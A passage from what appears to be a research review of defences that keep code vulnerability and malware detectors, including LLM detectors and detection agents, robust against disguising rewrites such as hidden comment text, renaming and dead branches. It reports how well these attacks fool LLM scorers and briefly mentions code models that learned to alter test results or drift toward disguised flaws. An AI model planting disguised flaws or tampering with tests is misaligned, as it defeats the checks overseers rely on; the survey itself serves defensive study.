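Sun and colleagues tried the simplest kind of cleaning, which deletes all comments and preprocessor lines. Three of their five rewrites hide text in those places, and the success rate of all three fell to zero. This was almost certain, because cleaning the rewritten function gives the same code as cleaning the original. Cleaning leaves the other two rewrites, renaming and dead branches, unchanged.

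The benefit depends on how much the two surviving rewrites weaken a given detector. Their separate success rates limit how high or low the combined rate can be for an attacker who can use either one. The combined rate is lowest if one rewrite works only on functions where the other also works, and highest if the two never work on the same function.

| Detector | Attack success, any of the five rewrites | Attack success, renaming or dead branch |
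|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.7% | 60% to 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 99.4% | 63% to 90% |
| CodeAstra | 95.0% | 72% to 77% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 87.7% | 2% to 3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.0% | 31% to 50% |
| GPT-5-mini | 44.0% | 18% to 28% |

These limits assume that the two rewrites work as well on cleaned code as on the original code. StarCoder2 gains most because nearly all its failures came from one preprocessor rewrite. But the table covers only text that Sun and colleagues had optimised on another model. When they optimised it on the detector itself, the dead branch alone flipped 33% of StarCoder2's correct verdicts, 87% of Llama's and 98% of CodeAstra's. Cleaning could also remove obvious dead branches, but no procedure can recognise every piece of code that never runs.

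Cleaning also changed verdicts on code that nobody had attacked. After cleaning, Llama flagged 1,685 of the 5,000 vulnerable functions instead of 1,552, an increase of 8.6%. The increase was 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 0.1% for CodeAstra. Sun and colleagues consider this instability a drawback of the method, but it also shows that comments and preprocessor lines had influenced the verdicts.

However, the figures for harmless functions suggest that cleaning made these detectors slightly better. Llama and Qwen flagged a larger share of the vulnerable functions than of the harmless ones, and after cleaning this gap grew from 14 to 16 percentage points for Llama and from 11 to 14 for Qwen. CodeAstra flagged slightly more of the harmless functions than of the vulnerable ones before cleaning, and 6 points fewer after. With only 500 harmless functions, the smaller changes could be due to chance.

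A bigger concern is that some preprocessor lines matter. For example, C programmers use them to set the size of a buffer, and without that size, a detector may be unable to determine whether a message fits.

### Voting over renamed copies

Sun and colleagues also tested a majority-vote defence that keeps the whole function. They made five copies of each function, replaced up to two randomly chosen names in each copy with random ones, and took the detector's majority verdict. For attacks using names optimised on the detector itself, voting lowered the success rate from 43.5% to 34.6% on Llama, from 85.4% to 82.7% on CodeAstra and from 16.3% to 14.6% on StarCoder2.

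The researchers conclude that optimised names withstand small random changes to the code. But most of the copies probably still contained the attacker's name. If a function has ten names and each copy changes two, the attacker's name disappears from one copy in five on average, and the chance that it disappears from at least three of the five copies is about 6%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a stronger version that replaces every name in every copy. That version would remove the attacker's name but also helpful names, and random names had flipped 7% to 30% of correct verdicts in the earlier tests. Either version needs five detector calls per function instead of one.

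### Restoring the code before the search

A detection agent could try to undo a rewrite before it looks for flaws. Zhu and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. They wanted to slow down attackers, but a company whose own agent reviews disguised code faces the same task. The agent could first spend up to $8, four times its usual search budget, rewriting the codebase to make the vulnerability easier to find. It then searched the rewritten code. In different runs, the researchers told it nothing about the rewriting, told it that someone had transformed the code, or named the transformation.

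With information about which transformation had been applied, the agent's success rate rose 25.9 percentage points on textbook obfuscations but only 3.5 points on ordinary development edits. Its success rate on the edited code was still 30.1 points lower than on the original.

The 25.9-point gain may overstate how well restoration works on textbook rewrites in general. The six textbook rewrites in the main experiment lowered this agent's performance by only about 18 points on average, from 63.3% to 45.0%. The larger gain therefore probably comes from the most damaging rewrites, such as renaming, unless the agent made the code easier to search than the original.

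Zhu and colleagues suggest that ordinary edits are hard to reverse because they look like normal programming. An agent that sees a variable called `v0` can tell that a meaningful name is missing and work out a better one from how the program uses the variable. A shared helper function doesn't stand out in this way, since most well-written programs contain many. Even an agent that knows to look for added helpers can't easily tell which ones are new. Moving all the helpers back would not recreate the original, and Zhu and colleagues found that edits of this kind also lower success when applied in reverse.

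A defender would rarely know which transformation an author had used, so the 3.5 points come from unusually favourable conditions. The restored code also needs the same checks as any other rewrite, because an agent that accidentally fixed the flaw while cleaning the code would then find nothing.

### How adversarial training works

Retraining changes the detector instead of the code. In adversarial training, the developer retrains it on rewritten samples that fooled it or a similar detector. McFadden and colleagues give the standard mathematical form of the goal, which in slightly different notation is

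min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *x′* in *R*(*x*) of *L*(*f*(*x′*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a program from the training data, *y* is its correct label, and *f* is the detector, with adjustable weights *θ*. The set *R*(*x*) contains every version of *x* that the permitted rewrites can produce. The loss *L* measures how wrong the detector is. The inner part finds the version of each program with the highest loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights to minimize the average of these losses.

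Suppose a detector gives a vulnerable function a 90% probability of being vulnerable. The probability falls to 67% after renaming and to 10% after someone adds dead code. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so the three losses are about 0.1, 0.4 and 2.3. Ordinary training would use the loss of 0.1 and hardly change the detector, while adversarial training uses the loss of 2.3. The adjusted detector will have new weak points, so the developer repeats the search and training for several rounds.

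Training with the formula does not protect the detector against rewrites outside *R*(*x*). In practice, the search may also miss the most damaging rewrite in *R*(*x*), and then the detector never trains on it.

### Training on one rewrite and testing on another

A simpler experiment by Risse and Böhme shows why the choice of rewrites matters. They applied one kind of edit to the whole training set, without searching for the versions that fooled the detector most. They then tested the retrained detectors, six small, now outdated models, on functions rewritten with either the same edit or a different one.

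Retraining the detector on the same edit used to test it recovered 69.0% of the lost accuracy on the Devign dataset and 66.2% of the lost F1 score on the VulDeePecker dataset. Retraining on a different edit made the losses larger than with no retraining, by 30.2% on Devign and 77.5% on VulDeePecker.

The 77.5% figure overstates the harm because it averages each model's percentage change. One model's loss grew by more than 200%, but only from 0.6 to 2.0 points, while two models' losses shrank slightly. The average loss across the six models grew from 4.3 to 5.9 points on VulDeePecker and from 2.5 to 3.2 points on Devign.

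Risse and Böhme's training design may also have caused some of the harm, because it replaced every training function with its rewritten version instead of adding rewritten copies to the originals. If every training function has an extra comment, for instance, a test function without that comment differs from the training data even before any other edit. Applying a random edit to each training function worked better, and the detectors recovered part of the loss even with the tested edit left out of training. However, some of the edits are similar, such as different ways of adding a comment, so the mixture often contained an edit like the one left out.

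### Retraining an LLM detector

Sun and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of all five of their rewrites, along with unmodified vulnerable functions and 500 harmless ones. They then optimised new attack text against the retrained model, which is a much fairer test than reusing the old text.

| Measure | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, comment | 42.0% | 0.2% |
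| Attack success, inactive code block | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, unused macro | 65.5% | 16.9% |
| Attack success, dead branch | 86.7% | 68.2% |
| Attack success, renaming | 43.5% | 89.6% |
| Complete resistance | 0.13% | 3.88% |
| Recall on unmodified code | 31.0% | 24.7% |

Worst-case recall rose from 0.04% to only about 1%. The same change reduced the model's recall on ordinary code by a fifth.

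Renaming became twice as effective even though the training data included renamed functions. Training on a kind of rewrite therefore doesn't guarantee protection against new examples of it. A likely reason is that the comment and preprocessor rewrites always put the attack text inside the same recognisable syntax, which the model could learn to detect whatever the text was. A renamed variable has no such syntax around it, so the model may have learned only the names in its training data.

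The training mix would also have encouraged this shortcut. Every rewritten function in it was vulnerable, so the model could do well by treating the frame as a sign of vulnerability. Sun and colleagues likewise describe the model as overcorrecting towards "vulnerable" on suspicious-looking code. They give no false positive rate for the retrained model, so some of the improvement may come from flagging any function with such a frame. Adding rewritten harmless functions to the training data would discourage that.

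The model had only one round of retraining. Further rounds might have reduced its new weakness to renaming, or moved the weakness somewhere else.

### When the attacker's options are fixed

The most successful retraining was in malware detection, in a study where the attacker and defender had the same fixed list of changes. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) studied a machine-learning component of a commercial antivirus product. The component reads reports of what a program did in a sandbox, including the files it opened and the commands it ran. An attacker could add entries of any kind to these reports and replace most existing ones, but could not remove any.

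The researchers trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, added its successful disguises to the training data, retrained the detector, and repeated this 15 times. They then trained a new attacker from scratch and tested it on programs held back from the earlier rounds. The attack success rate fell from 73.8% to zero with up to 1,000 changes per report, and from 80.2% to 1.6% with up to 2,000. Accuracy on unmodified programs stayed at about 99%.

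The effect of retraining depended on which disguises the detector trained on. The team also tried the usual method from image recognition, which calculates the most damaging changes to the detector's numerical input without checking whether a real program could produce them. Retraining this way left the attack success rate at about 72%.

Retraining also changed what the detector relied on. Before retraining, it depended heavily on files, whose names an attacker can change. Afterwards, it gave more weight to registry keys (Windows settings) and to the system functions that a program looks up. An attacker could add functions but not replace the existing ones, because that might break the malware. This suggests that the detector had learned to use evidence that is harder to disguise, rather than memorising a set of tricks.

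The conditions were favourable, though. The malware came from only three families, which the team chose because they still act maliciously offline. The attacker edited the reports instead of the programs, because running every modified program would have taken about seven years instead of 45 hours. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also warn that a hardened model is "biased towards specific kinds of distributional shifts" rather than robust in general.

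Many evaluations never test for this bias. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that the developers of EXE-scanner, a malware detector trained entirely on disguised samples, tested it with the same attacks that produced its training data.

### When the attacker gains new options

To test how far retraining protects a detector, McFadden and colleagues hardened seven designs of Android malware detector, using either their own learned policy for disguising malware or the older attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. Both attacks add pieces of code from harmless apps. After 15 rounds of retraining, the researchers ran each attack again with full access to the detector.

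| Attack used in retraining | Success of the learned policy afterwards | Success of the older attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Older attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Retraining against the learned policy thus also protected the detectors from an attack they had not trained on, so protection can extend to a new strategy as long as that strategy uses changes the detectors saw in training. Retraining against the older attack helps less because that attack always picks the piece of code that looks best at that moment, so it keeps reusing the same few pieces. The policy tries many combinations while it learns, which gives the detectors more varied examples.

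After retraining against the policy, the older attack still succeeded 51.2% of the time on HCC, a neural network, compared with 4% to 17% on the other six detectors. Retraining also lowered the detectors' average F1 score on undisguised apps in the first month of testing from 80.4 to 74.8. The score for one detector, SecSVM, fell from 78.7 to 60.8.

The researchers then repeated the retraining with only half the pieces of code. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time. They gave the attacker the missing pieces in steps, and the success rate reached 91.3% once it had all of them.

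The attacker used the same class of rewrite as before, taking the new pieces from harmless apps and adding them in the same way. The detectors seem to have learned to discount the particular features they saw in training, while still counting features they had never seen in disguised malware as signs of a harmless app. A defender can't solve this by collecting more pieces once, because developers keep publishing new apps that an attacker can borrow from.

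Malware also changes, so companies have to keep updating their detectors, and ordinary updates can undo the hardening. McFadden and colleagues followed the detectors for three years. In some versions, the detector learned from 400 newly labelled apps each month.

| How the detector was maintained | F1 over three years | Success of the original attack over three years |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 26.7 | 99.9% |
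| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Adversarial training, then monthly updates with disguised apps included | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Including disguised apps in every update kept nearly all the benefit of both methods. But the attacker in this experiment never retrained its policy against the updated detectors, so the 0.6% success rate is far too low for an attacker who does. In the earlier tests, where the attacker could learn from the hardened detector, the policy still succeeded 9.9% of the time.

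### Retraining on language-model rewrites

To make the training data for its JavaScript classifier more varied, Unit 42 had a language model write 10,000 new versions of malicious scripts from 2021 and earlier. After retraining with these added, detection of real malicious scripts from 2022 and later rose by 10%.

That result is useful because the later scripts came from actual attackers, not from the company's own rewriting tool. Many phishing scripts are modified copies of older ones, so training on modified copies should help. But Unit 42 does not say how the false positive rate changed. It also reports no new attack on the retrained classifier, so it is unknown how often the method that fooled the earlier version 88% of the time would still work.

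Tran and colleagues did run such a test, on their classifiers for Android malware families. They used one language model to rewrite functions for the training data and a different one to rewrite the test samples. On rewritten versions of samples that the classifier had trained on, accuracy rose from 48% to as much as 72%, depending on the method. On rewritten versions of new samples, it rose from 34% to at most 44%, compared with 95% on ordinary test samples.

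Much of this gain didn't require a language model.

| Change to the training data | Accuracy on rewritten familiar samples | Accuracy on rewritten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 34% |
| Random removal of functions | 63% | 39% |
| Random noise in the numerical summaries of all functions | 72% | 43% |
| Functions rewritten by a language model | 67% | 43% |
| Groups of functions reorganised by a language model | 70% | 44% |

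The last row shows the version that focused on the functions that most influenced the classifier. Each figure comes from 100 samples, so a difference of a few points between methods means little. Random noise, which takes almost no work to add, did about as well as rewriting the code. So the classifier may have learned to tolerate small changes of any kind more than it learned how language models rewrite programs. Tran and colleagues do not claim that the protection extends to every language-model rewrite.

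### Finding the right labels

All these retraining methods require the correct label for each disguised sample. The developer gets it by rewriting a program already known to be vulnerable or malicious and keeping the label. Correct labels are harder to get for a developer who uses a detector to reward a code model, because the model writes new programs and nobody knows which contain flaws. The most useful training samples would be the flawed programs that the detector marked as safe, but the detector's own output can't identify them.

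A developer could plant known flaws in programs, disguise them and retrain the detector on the disguised programs. This would prepare the detector for the disguises the developer thought of, but the code model could still drift towards others. To catch those, the developer would need another way to find flaws in code the detector had cleared, such as running the program and searching for a proof-of-concept input that triggers a flaw.

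## Which designs resist rewriting by construction, and where are the limits?

Cleaning the code and retraining the detector work mainly against rewrites that the defender has prepared for. Other designs are meant to rule out a whole class of rewrites in advance, including ones nobody has tried yet. A mathematical limit on how large that class can be applies to every scorer, from a simple rule to the most capable agent.

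### What no scorer can do

No scorer can detect buffer overflows perfectly, which would mean always finishing and flagging exactly the programs that can overflow. If such a scorer existed, someone could take any program *A* and build a new program that first imitates *A*, with no risk of an overflow, and then copies a long message into a space that is too small. The new program would overflow if *A* eventually stops, and would never reach the copy if *A* runs forever. Running the scorer on the new program would therefore show whether *A* stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every *A*.

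Henry Gordon Rice proved the general version in 1951. His theorem covers every property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide such a property correctly in every case.

The theorem implies that any scorer that always reaches a verdict, and flags some programs but clears others, will give different verdicts to some pair of programs that behave identically. Otherwise its verdicts would depend only on behaviour, and by the theorem it would have to flag every program or none. This result assumes computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so checking them all is possible in principle, but even a small program has far too many to check in practice.

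Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, reached a similar result for viruses, which are programs that copy themselves into other programs. He imagined a program that runs the detector on itself, then does nothing if the detector labels it a virus and spreads if it doesn't, so the detector is wrong either way. Selçuk, Orhan and Batur's *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis* reports a small gap in this argument, which fails if the detector is itself a virus. Cohen later gave a more formal proof based on Turing's result.

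Cohen used the same trick to show that no procedure can always tell whether two variants of a virus are equivalent. According to Selçuk and colleagues, David Chess and Steve White went further in 2000. They showed that, in theory, there are viruses that no program can detect without false alarms, even if the program's author has a complete sample of the virus and has fully analysed it.

These programs are artificial, but Cohen's example depends on access to the detector, which real attackers often have. He concluded that one can build a detector for any particular virus, but also a virus that evades any particular detector.

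### What the limit leaves open

*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) argues that such results are a reason to redefine the problem, not to give up on it. One way is to accept false alarms. A scorer could clear a function only if it can show that every copied message fits its space, and flag everything else. If its reasoning is sound, it never clears a function with an overflow, however the function is written, so its complete resistance is 100%. The instability that Rice's theorem requires is then confined to harmless code, where some functions will pass in one form and be flagged in another. The scorer is useful only if there are not too many of these.

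Another way is to restrict the code. The overflow from the first section cannot happen in a language that checks the length of every copy, so nobody has to detect it. Limiting a program's running time or memory also makes many questions decidable. Selçuk and colleagues cite work showing that, with such limits, a program can determine whether one piece of malware is a rewritten variant of another. But the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time, though many cases may be easy.

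A third way is to score a different property. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) proposes a security risk assessment that a program can always complete for a large class of program behaviours. Developers who use such a scorer have to decide whether the risk it measures is close enough to the harm they want to prevent.

### Scores that added code cannot lower

Many malware detectors fail because harmless-looking additions outweigh the signs of danger. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) works out what a detector needs to withstand any number of permitted changes. Most guarantees for machine-learning models cover only small changes, so they are of little use against an attacker who can add unlimited code.

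Their definition starts from a list *M* of changes that the attacker can make. Write *P* ≤ *P′* if some sequence of these changes turns program *P* into program *P′*. The detector turns a program into features *φ*(*P*), calculates a score *f*(*φ*(*P*)), and flags the program if the score reaches a threshold *τ*. It is robust against *M* if, whenever *P* ≤ *P′*,

*f*(*φ*(*P*)) ≥ *τ* implies *f*(*φ*(*P′*)) ≥ *τ*

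In other words, a flagged program stays flagged. A harmless program may still become flagged after a change.

Their first proposition is that a detector is robust against *M* if no change in *M* can lower any feature and raising a feature can never lower the score. A detector that meets both conditions is monotone.

In an invented example, a score gives 2 points for each call to `CreateFile` and 3 for each call that encrypts data, and flags any program with at least 5 points. A malicious program that makes one call of each kind scores exactly 5. The table compares this score with two others. One also subtracts a point for each call that opens a window. The other counts `CreateFile` together with an equivalent call, which Gimenez and colleagues name `CreateFileEx` in their example.

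| Version of the malicious program | Points off for windows | No points off | No points off, file calls counted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Three window calls added | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| `CreateFile` swapped for `CreateFileEx` | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Without the subtraction, the author cannot lower the score by adding window calls. But the swap still lowers it, because it replaces a call that earned points with one that earns none. Counting the two calls together fixes this, because the swap lowers one count by 1 and raises the other by 1, so the total stays the same. If the calls earn *a* and *b* points, the swap changes the score by *b* − *a*, so *b* must be at least *a* to keep the score from falling. If the author can also swap in the other direction, *a* and *b* must be equal.

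Resistance to rewriting also depends on the choice of feature. Adding code cannot reduce the number of encryption calls in a program, but it can reduce their share of all calls. If 10 of a program's 100 calls encrypt data, adding 100 other calls reduces the share from 10% to 5%. Many standard malware features are shares of this kind.

The second proposition, the converse of the first, is that every robust detector has a monotone form if its features are suitably processed. The proof ranks programs by the detector's score and uses that ranking as the new feature, so it shows that a monotone form exists but doesn't show how to find one without already having the robust detector. The proof also assumes that a permitted change never lowers the score, whereas the definition only requires that the score not fall below the threshold. Using the detector's binary verdict instead of its score fixes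 this.

Gimenez and colleagues built the idea into a neural network called ERDALT, which uses examples of attacks to learn which calls to count together. Its first layer computes weighted sums of the features, and training adjusts the weights towards sums that no known change can lower. The rest of the network is monotone. They prove that ERDALT is robust if attacks can change the features in only finitely many ways, the training data includes all of these changes, and none of them lowers any of the first layer's sums. In practice nobody knows every possible change, so they call the network empirically robust.

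### What monotone detectors cost

To test these designs, the team trained detectors on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless Windows programs. They ran eight ready-made attacks, each for up to a minute, on 200 malicious programs that the detector had flagged. Accuracy in the table is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a detector scores a random malicious program higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. EMBER is a standard set of several thousand features.

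| Detector | Features | Accuracy | Complete resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Boosted trees, monotone | EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Boosted trees, monotone | 40 chosen by hand | 76.2% | 100% |
| Random forest | EMBER, only those that known attacks never lowered | 95.2% | 100% |
| Boosted trees, monotone | EMBER, only those that known attacks never lowered | 86.7% | 100% |
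| ERDALT | Learned combinations of EMBER features | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | Learned combinations of EMBER features | 85.5% | 100% |

Most of the protection came from the choice of features. Making the score monotone did not help on the full EMBER set, because attackers can lower the values of many of its features. On the 40 hand-picked features, ordinary boosted trees already resisted the attacks on 198 of the 200 programs. Making the trees monotone protected the other two but lowered accuracy by 16 points.

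The invented score shows why accuracy falls. A backup program also creates files and encrypts data, so it scores 5 too, and evidence that it is harmless cannot lower the score.

In return, the monotone design is guaranteed to resist additions that the eight attacks never tried, a benefit the experiment could not measure. The random forest has no such guarantee. Its perfect result on 200 programs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. The developers also chose its features using 1,033 attack examples, apparently from the same software package as the test attacks, so a new kind of attack might succeed more often.

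The guarantee also depends on the list of permitted changes. Gimenez and colleagues chose the 40 features to be hard to change without the malware's source code, which a criminal who buys a finished program would lack. The original author has the source code, and so does a code model that writes the program. The accuracy figures also don't measure how many malicious programs each detector would catch at a low false positive rate, which is the relevant measure when nearly all incoming software is harmless.

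Monotone detectors suit malware much better than vulnerabilities. Programmers often repair a vulnerability by adding something, such as a missing length check. Since additions can never lower a monotone detector's score, a detector that flagged the original function must also flag the repaired one. A designer could avoid this by counting only copy operations without a length check, but the detector would then have to work out whether each check protects the copy.

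### Following the program's structure

Program-structure detectors try to resist rewriting by tracing how values and control pass through the code, while ignoring names and layout. Selçuk and colleagues describe one that Mihai Christodorescu and colleagues built in 2005 to detect malware. It converts a compiled program into a simplified form and compares that form with handwritten templates of malicious behaviour, such as a loop that decrypts hidden code. Each comparison returns "yes" or "don't know".

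The detector recognised all 14 variants of the email worms Netsky and Bagle in its test. It missed all seven variants of a third worm, Sober, because the prototype could not follow calls into a Visual Basic library. It failed to process about 2% of the harmless programs and raised no false alarms on the rest. All the worms came from real attacks, and there is no sign that they were designed to evade a detector of this kind.

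Two years later, in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda examined what happens when a malware author does know how such a detector works. They tested a similar system, which searches a program for the steps a worm uses to copy its own file. It recognised three worms before rewriting and none afterwards, although the worms still worked. Two of four commercial virus scanners also missed all three rewritten worms. The other two missed only one each, because they matched some of the worms' stored data, which the rewrites had not changed.

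Moser and colleagues argued that the 2005 detector would fail for similar reasons, but they did not test this. They checked that their rewritten programs still worked. A set of 93 rewritten Linux tools passed all 210 tests in its test script, and only 11 of 774 other rewritten programs crashed. However, rewriting made the Linux programs 237% larger on average.

Moser and colleagues warn that treating such obvious disguise as suspicious in itself would cause false alarms, because companies also disguise legitimate software to protect their intellectual property. They recommend running the code as well as reading it. They consider the limits of static analysis less worrying for ordinary bugs, since nobody wrote that code to resist analysis. That reasoning doesn't apply to deliberately planted vulnerabilities, which may be written to resist it.

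*LLMxCPG* (2025) uses a language model to write search queries for a code property graph, which records a program's syntax, the order in which its statements can run, and how they depend on each other. The queries pick out a path that might contain a vulnerability, along with the code that affects it. A second model then checks this code, which is 68% to 91% smaller than the original, for vulnerabilities. Both models are adapted from 32-billion-parameter Qwen models that are now outdated.

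The extracted code contains no comments, so changes to comments cannot affect the verdict. Results for three other edits were mixed. The false positive rates below can be calculated from the reported precision and recall because the two test sets contained equal numbers of vulnerable and harmless functions.

| Edit | SVEN, recall | SVEN, false positive rate | PrimeVul, recall | PrimeVul, false positive rate |
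|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | about 75% | 45% | 0% |
| Parameters renamed | 70% | about 57% | 48% | 0% |
| Code that never runs added | 63% | about 37% | 33% | 0% |
| Code moved into a new function | 87% | about 61% | 68% | about 33% |

On SVEN, adding code that never runs removed at least a third of the correct detections and half of the false alarms, so the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate grew from about 20 to 26 percentage points. The edit seems to have made the detector more reluctant to flag anything, rather than worse at telling vulnerable code from harmless code. A lower threshold might recover many of the lost detections, but the detector's owner would need to know that the code had been rewritten before lowering the threshold. On PrimeVul, moving code into a new function made the detector flag more code. It caught 27 of the 40 vulnerable functions instead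 of 18, but also flagged 13 harmless ones instead of none.

These results do not test the structural part of the design, because the researchers edited the extracted code after the graph search had finished. If they had edited the original code before the search, the search might have discarded the added code, which would make the detector more robust than it appears in the table. The search might instead have followed the wrong path and left the flaw out of the extracted code.

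The search is a plausible weak point. Three security experts reviewed the queries for 25 functions the system had misjudged. They found that 40% of the queries looked for the wrong type of vulnerability and another 32% left out important context.

### Evidence from a running program

A working proof-of-concept input proves that a program is vulnerable and still works after any rewrite that preserves the program's behaviour, but failing to find one doesn't prove the program is safe. A search that keeps adding new inputs and running each one for longer will eventually find a triggering input if one exists, but it may never end if none does. Even a finite search can be impractical. A function that reads a single 8-byte value has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 585,000 years.

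Testers must therefore choose which inputs to try, and a rewrite can affect that choice, as it did for the detection agents. Hermann and colleagues note that fuzzers have the same weakness, because they may not reach every part of a program and can miss flaws that need very specific inputs. They also note that sanitizers slow the program substantially.

In the agent runs studied by Zhang and colleagues, each finished test took about 8% of a run, counting time spent on abandoned tests. This figure is an estimate based on a language model's judgment of how the agent spent its time. At that rate, settling every guess from an average run would take nearly three times as long as the run itself, and longer if the abandoned guesses were the hardest to settle. A release gate that blocked a change whenever a guess remained unsettled would therefore stop a lot of harmless code.

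Some tools calculate a triggering input instead of guessing it. Selçuk and colleagues describe MineSweeper, a 2008 tool that follows different paths through a program and records the conditions for each. A solver then looks for an input that satisfies those conditions. In tests on real malware with hidden triggers, MineSweeper found the trigger every time, in 2 to 28 minutes. It cannot find every trigger in every program, because that problem is undecidable too.

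Running the code is also less conclusive when the harm is not a crash, because the same action can be harmful or harmless depending on what the user wanted. Cohen illustrated this for viruses with a compiler that compiles a new version of itself. It fits his definition of a virus, but nobody would want a detector to stop it. Malware can also check whether it is running in a test environment and do nothing harmful there.

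### Testing function and security together

Joint tests run a program on two sets of inputs. The functional tests check that it does its job, and the security tests attack it. A program must pass both. Renaming variables or rearranging code doesn't help a vulnerable program pass, because the result depends only on how the program behaves when it runs. Deleting the vulnerable feature doesn't help either, because the program then fails the functional tests.

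The functional and security test results have to be combined for each program. If 60 of 100 programs pass the functional tests and 60 pass the security tests, anywhere from 20 to 60 could pass both. A training reward that adds separate scores for function and security has a related weakness, because a model can earn part of the reward while neglecting one of them.

The security tests must also work on programs that nobody has seen yet. A proof-of-concept input for a known flaw in one program may do nothing to another program written for the same task, so testers have to derive attacks from the task itself. For example, if the task is to store messages of up to 100 characters, every solution should safely handle an empty message, one of 101 characters, and a very long one.

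Joint tests depend on the tester thinking of an attack that would work. This is more likely for an accidental flaw than for one a model has planted on purpose, particularly if the model learned during training what the tests cover. The tester also has to make sure that the attacks can reach the program and that the program cannot alter the test results, something the models trained by Hu and colleagues learned to do. Someone also has to write both sets of tests for every task, which Wu and colleagues considered too expensive.

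### Proving that a flaw is absent

A formal proof covers every input instead of a sample. The programmer supplies the program, a precise statement of what it must never do, and a proof that it never does it. A separate program then checks each step of the proof. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because the checker only has to decide whether a given proof is valid. It rejects any program without a valid proof, including safe ones. A program that violates the statement has no valid proof, however it is rewritten, so a meaning-preserving rewrite cannot get it accepted.

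The guarantee covers only the stated property. A program proven never to overflow a buffer can still send its user's passwords to a stranger. Cohen (1987) observed in *Computer Viruses* that provably correct protection depends on a security policy that works against the attacks people carry out. Such a policy is harder to write for some flaws than for others. "Never write outside the reserved space" applies to almost any program, but "never show a customer's order to the wrong person" requires a definition of who the right person is.

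The training data for *LLMxCPG* shows how limited a "safe" label can be. Part of it came from FormAI-v2, a collection of 331,000 C programs written by language models. Its makers labelled the programs with a bounded model checker, which examines a program's possible runs up to a fixed limit. "Safe" meant that the checker had found none of the memory errors it looks for by default. *LLMxCPG* left out programs for which the checker timed out or reached no conclusion. That is reasonable for training data, but a release gate has to either block such a program or let it through.

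A proof about source code also relies on the tools that turn the code into a running program. Cohen's 1984 paper describes someone else's design for a compiler that detects when it is compiling a computer's login program and adds a secret way in for the compiler's author. The login program's source code and a proof about it would both be flawless, but the running program would still let the compiler's author in.

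### The designs compared

| Design | Resists | Fails against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the code | Rewrites in the parts it removes | Rewrites anywhere else | Can remove code that matters |
| Adversarial training | Rewrites similar to those in training | New kinds of rewrite and new material | Some accuracy on ordinary code, and regular retraining |
| Monotone detector | Any amount of added code, if additions cannot lower its features | Swaps and deletions that its features do not cover | 7 to 21 points of accuracy in the tests by Gimenez and colleagues |
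| Program-structure detector | Changes to comments and layout, and to names if the final judgement ignores them | Rewrites that hide how values or control pass through the code | Handwritten templates or a trained search model, and code that the tool can process |
| Clearing only code that the scorer can show to be safe | Every rewrite that keeps a flaw of the kind it covers | Kinds of flaw it does not cover | False alarms on harmless code |
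| Proof-of-concept input | Every rewrite that preserves behaviour, once someone has the input | Flaws whose trigger nobody finds | Long searches, with no clear answer when they fail |
| Joint tests of function and security | Disguised text and deleted features | Flaws that no test triggers | Two sets of tests for every task |
| Formal proof | Every rewrite, for the property proved | Harm that the statement leaves out, and faulty tools | A precise statement and a proof for each program |
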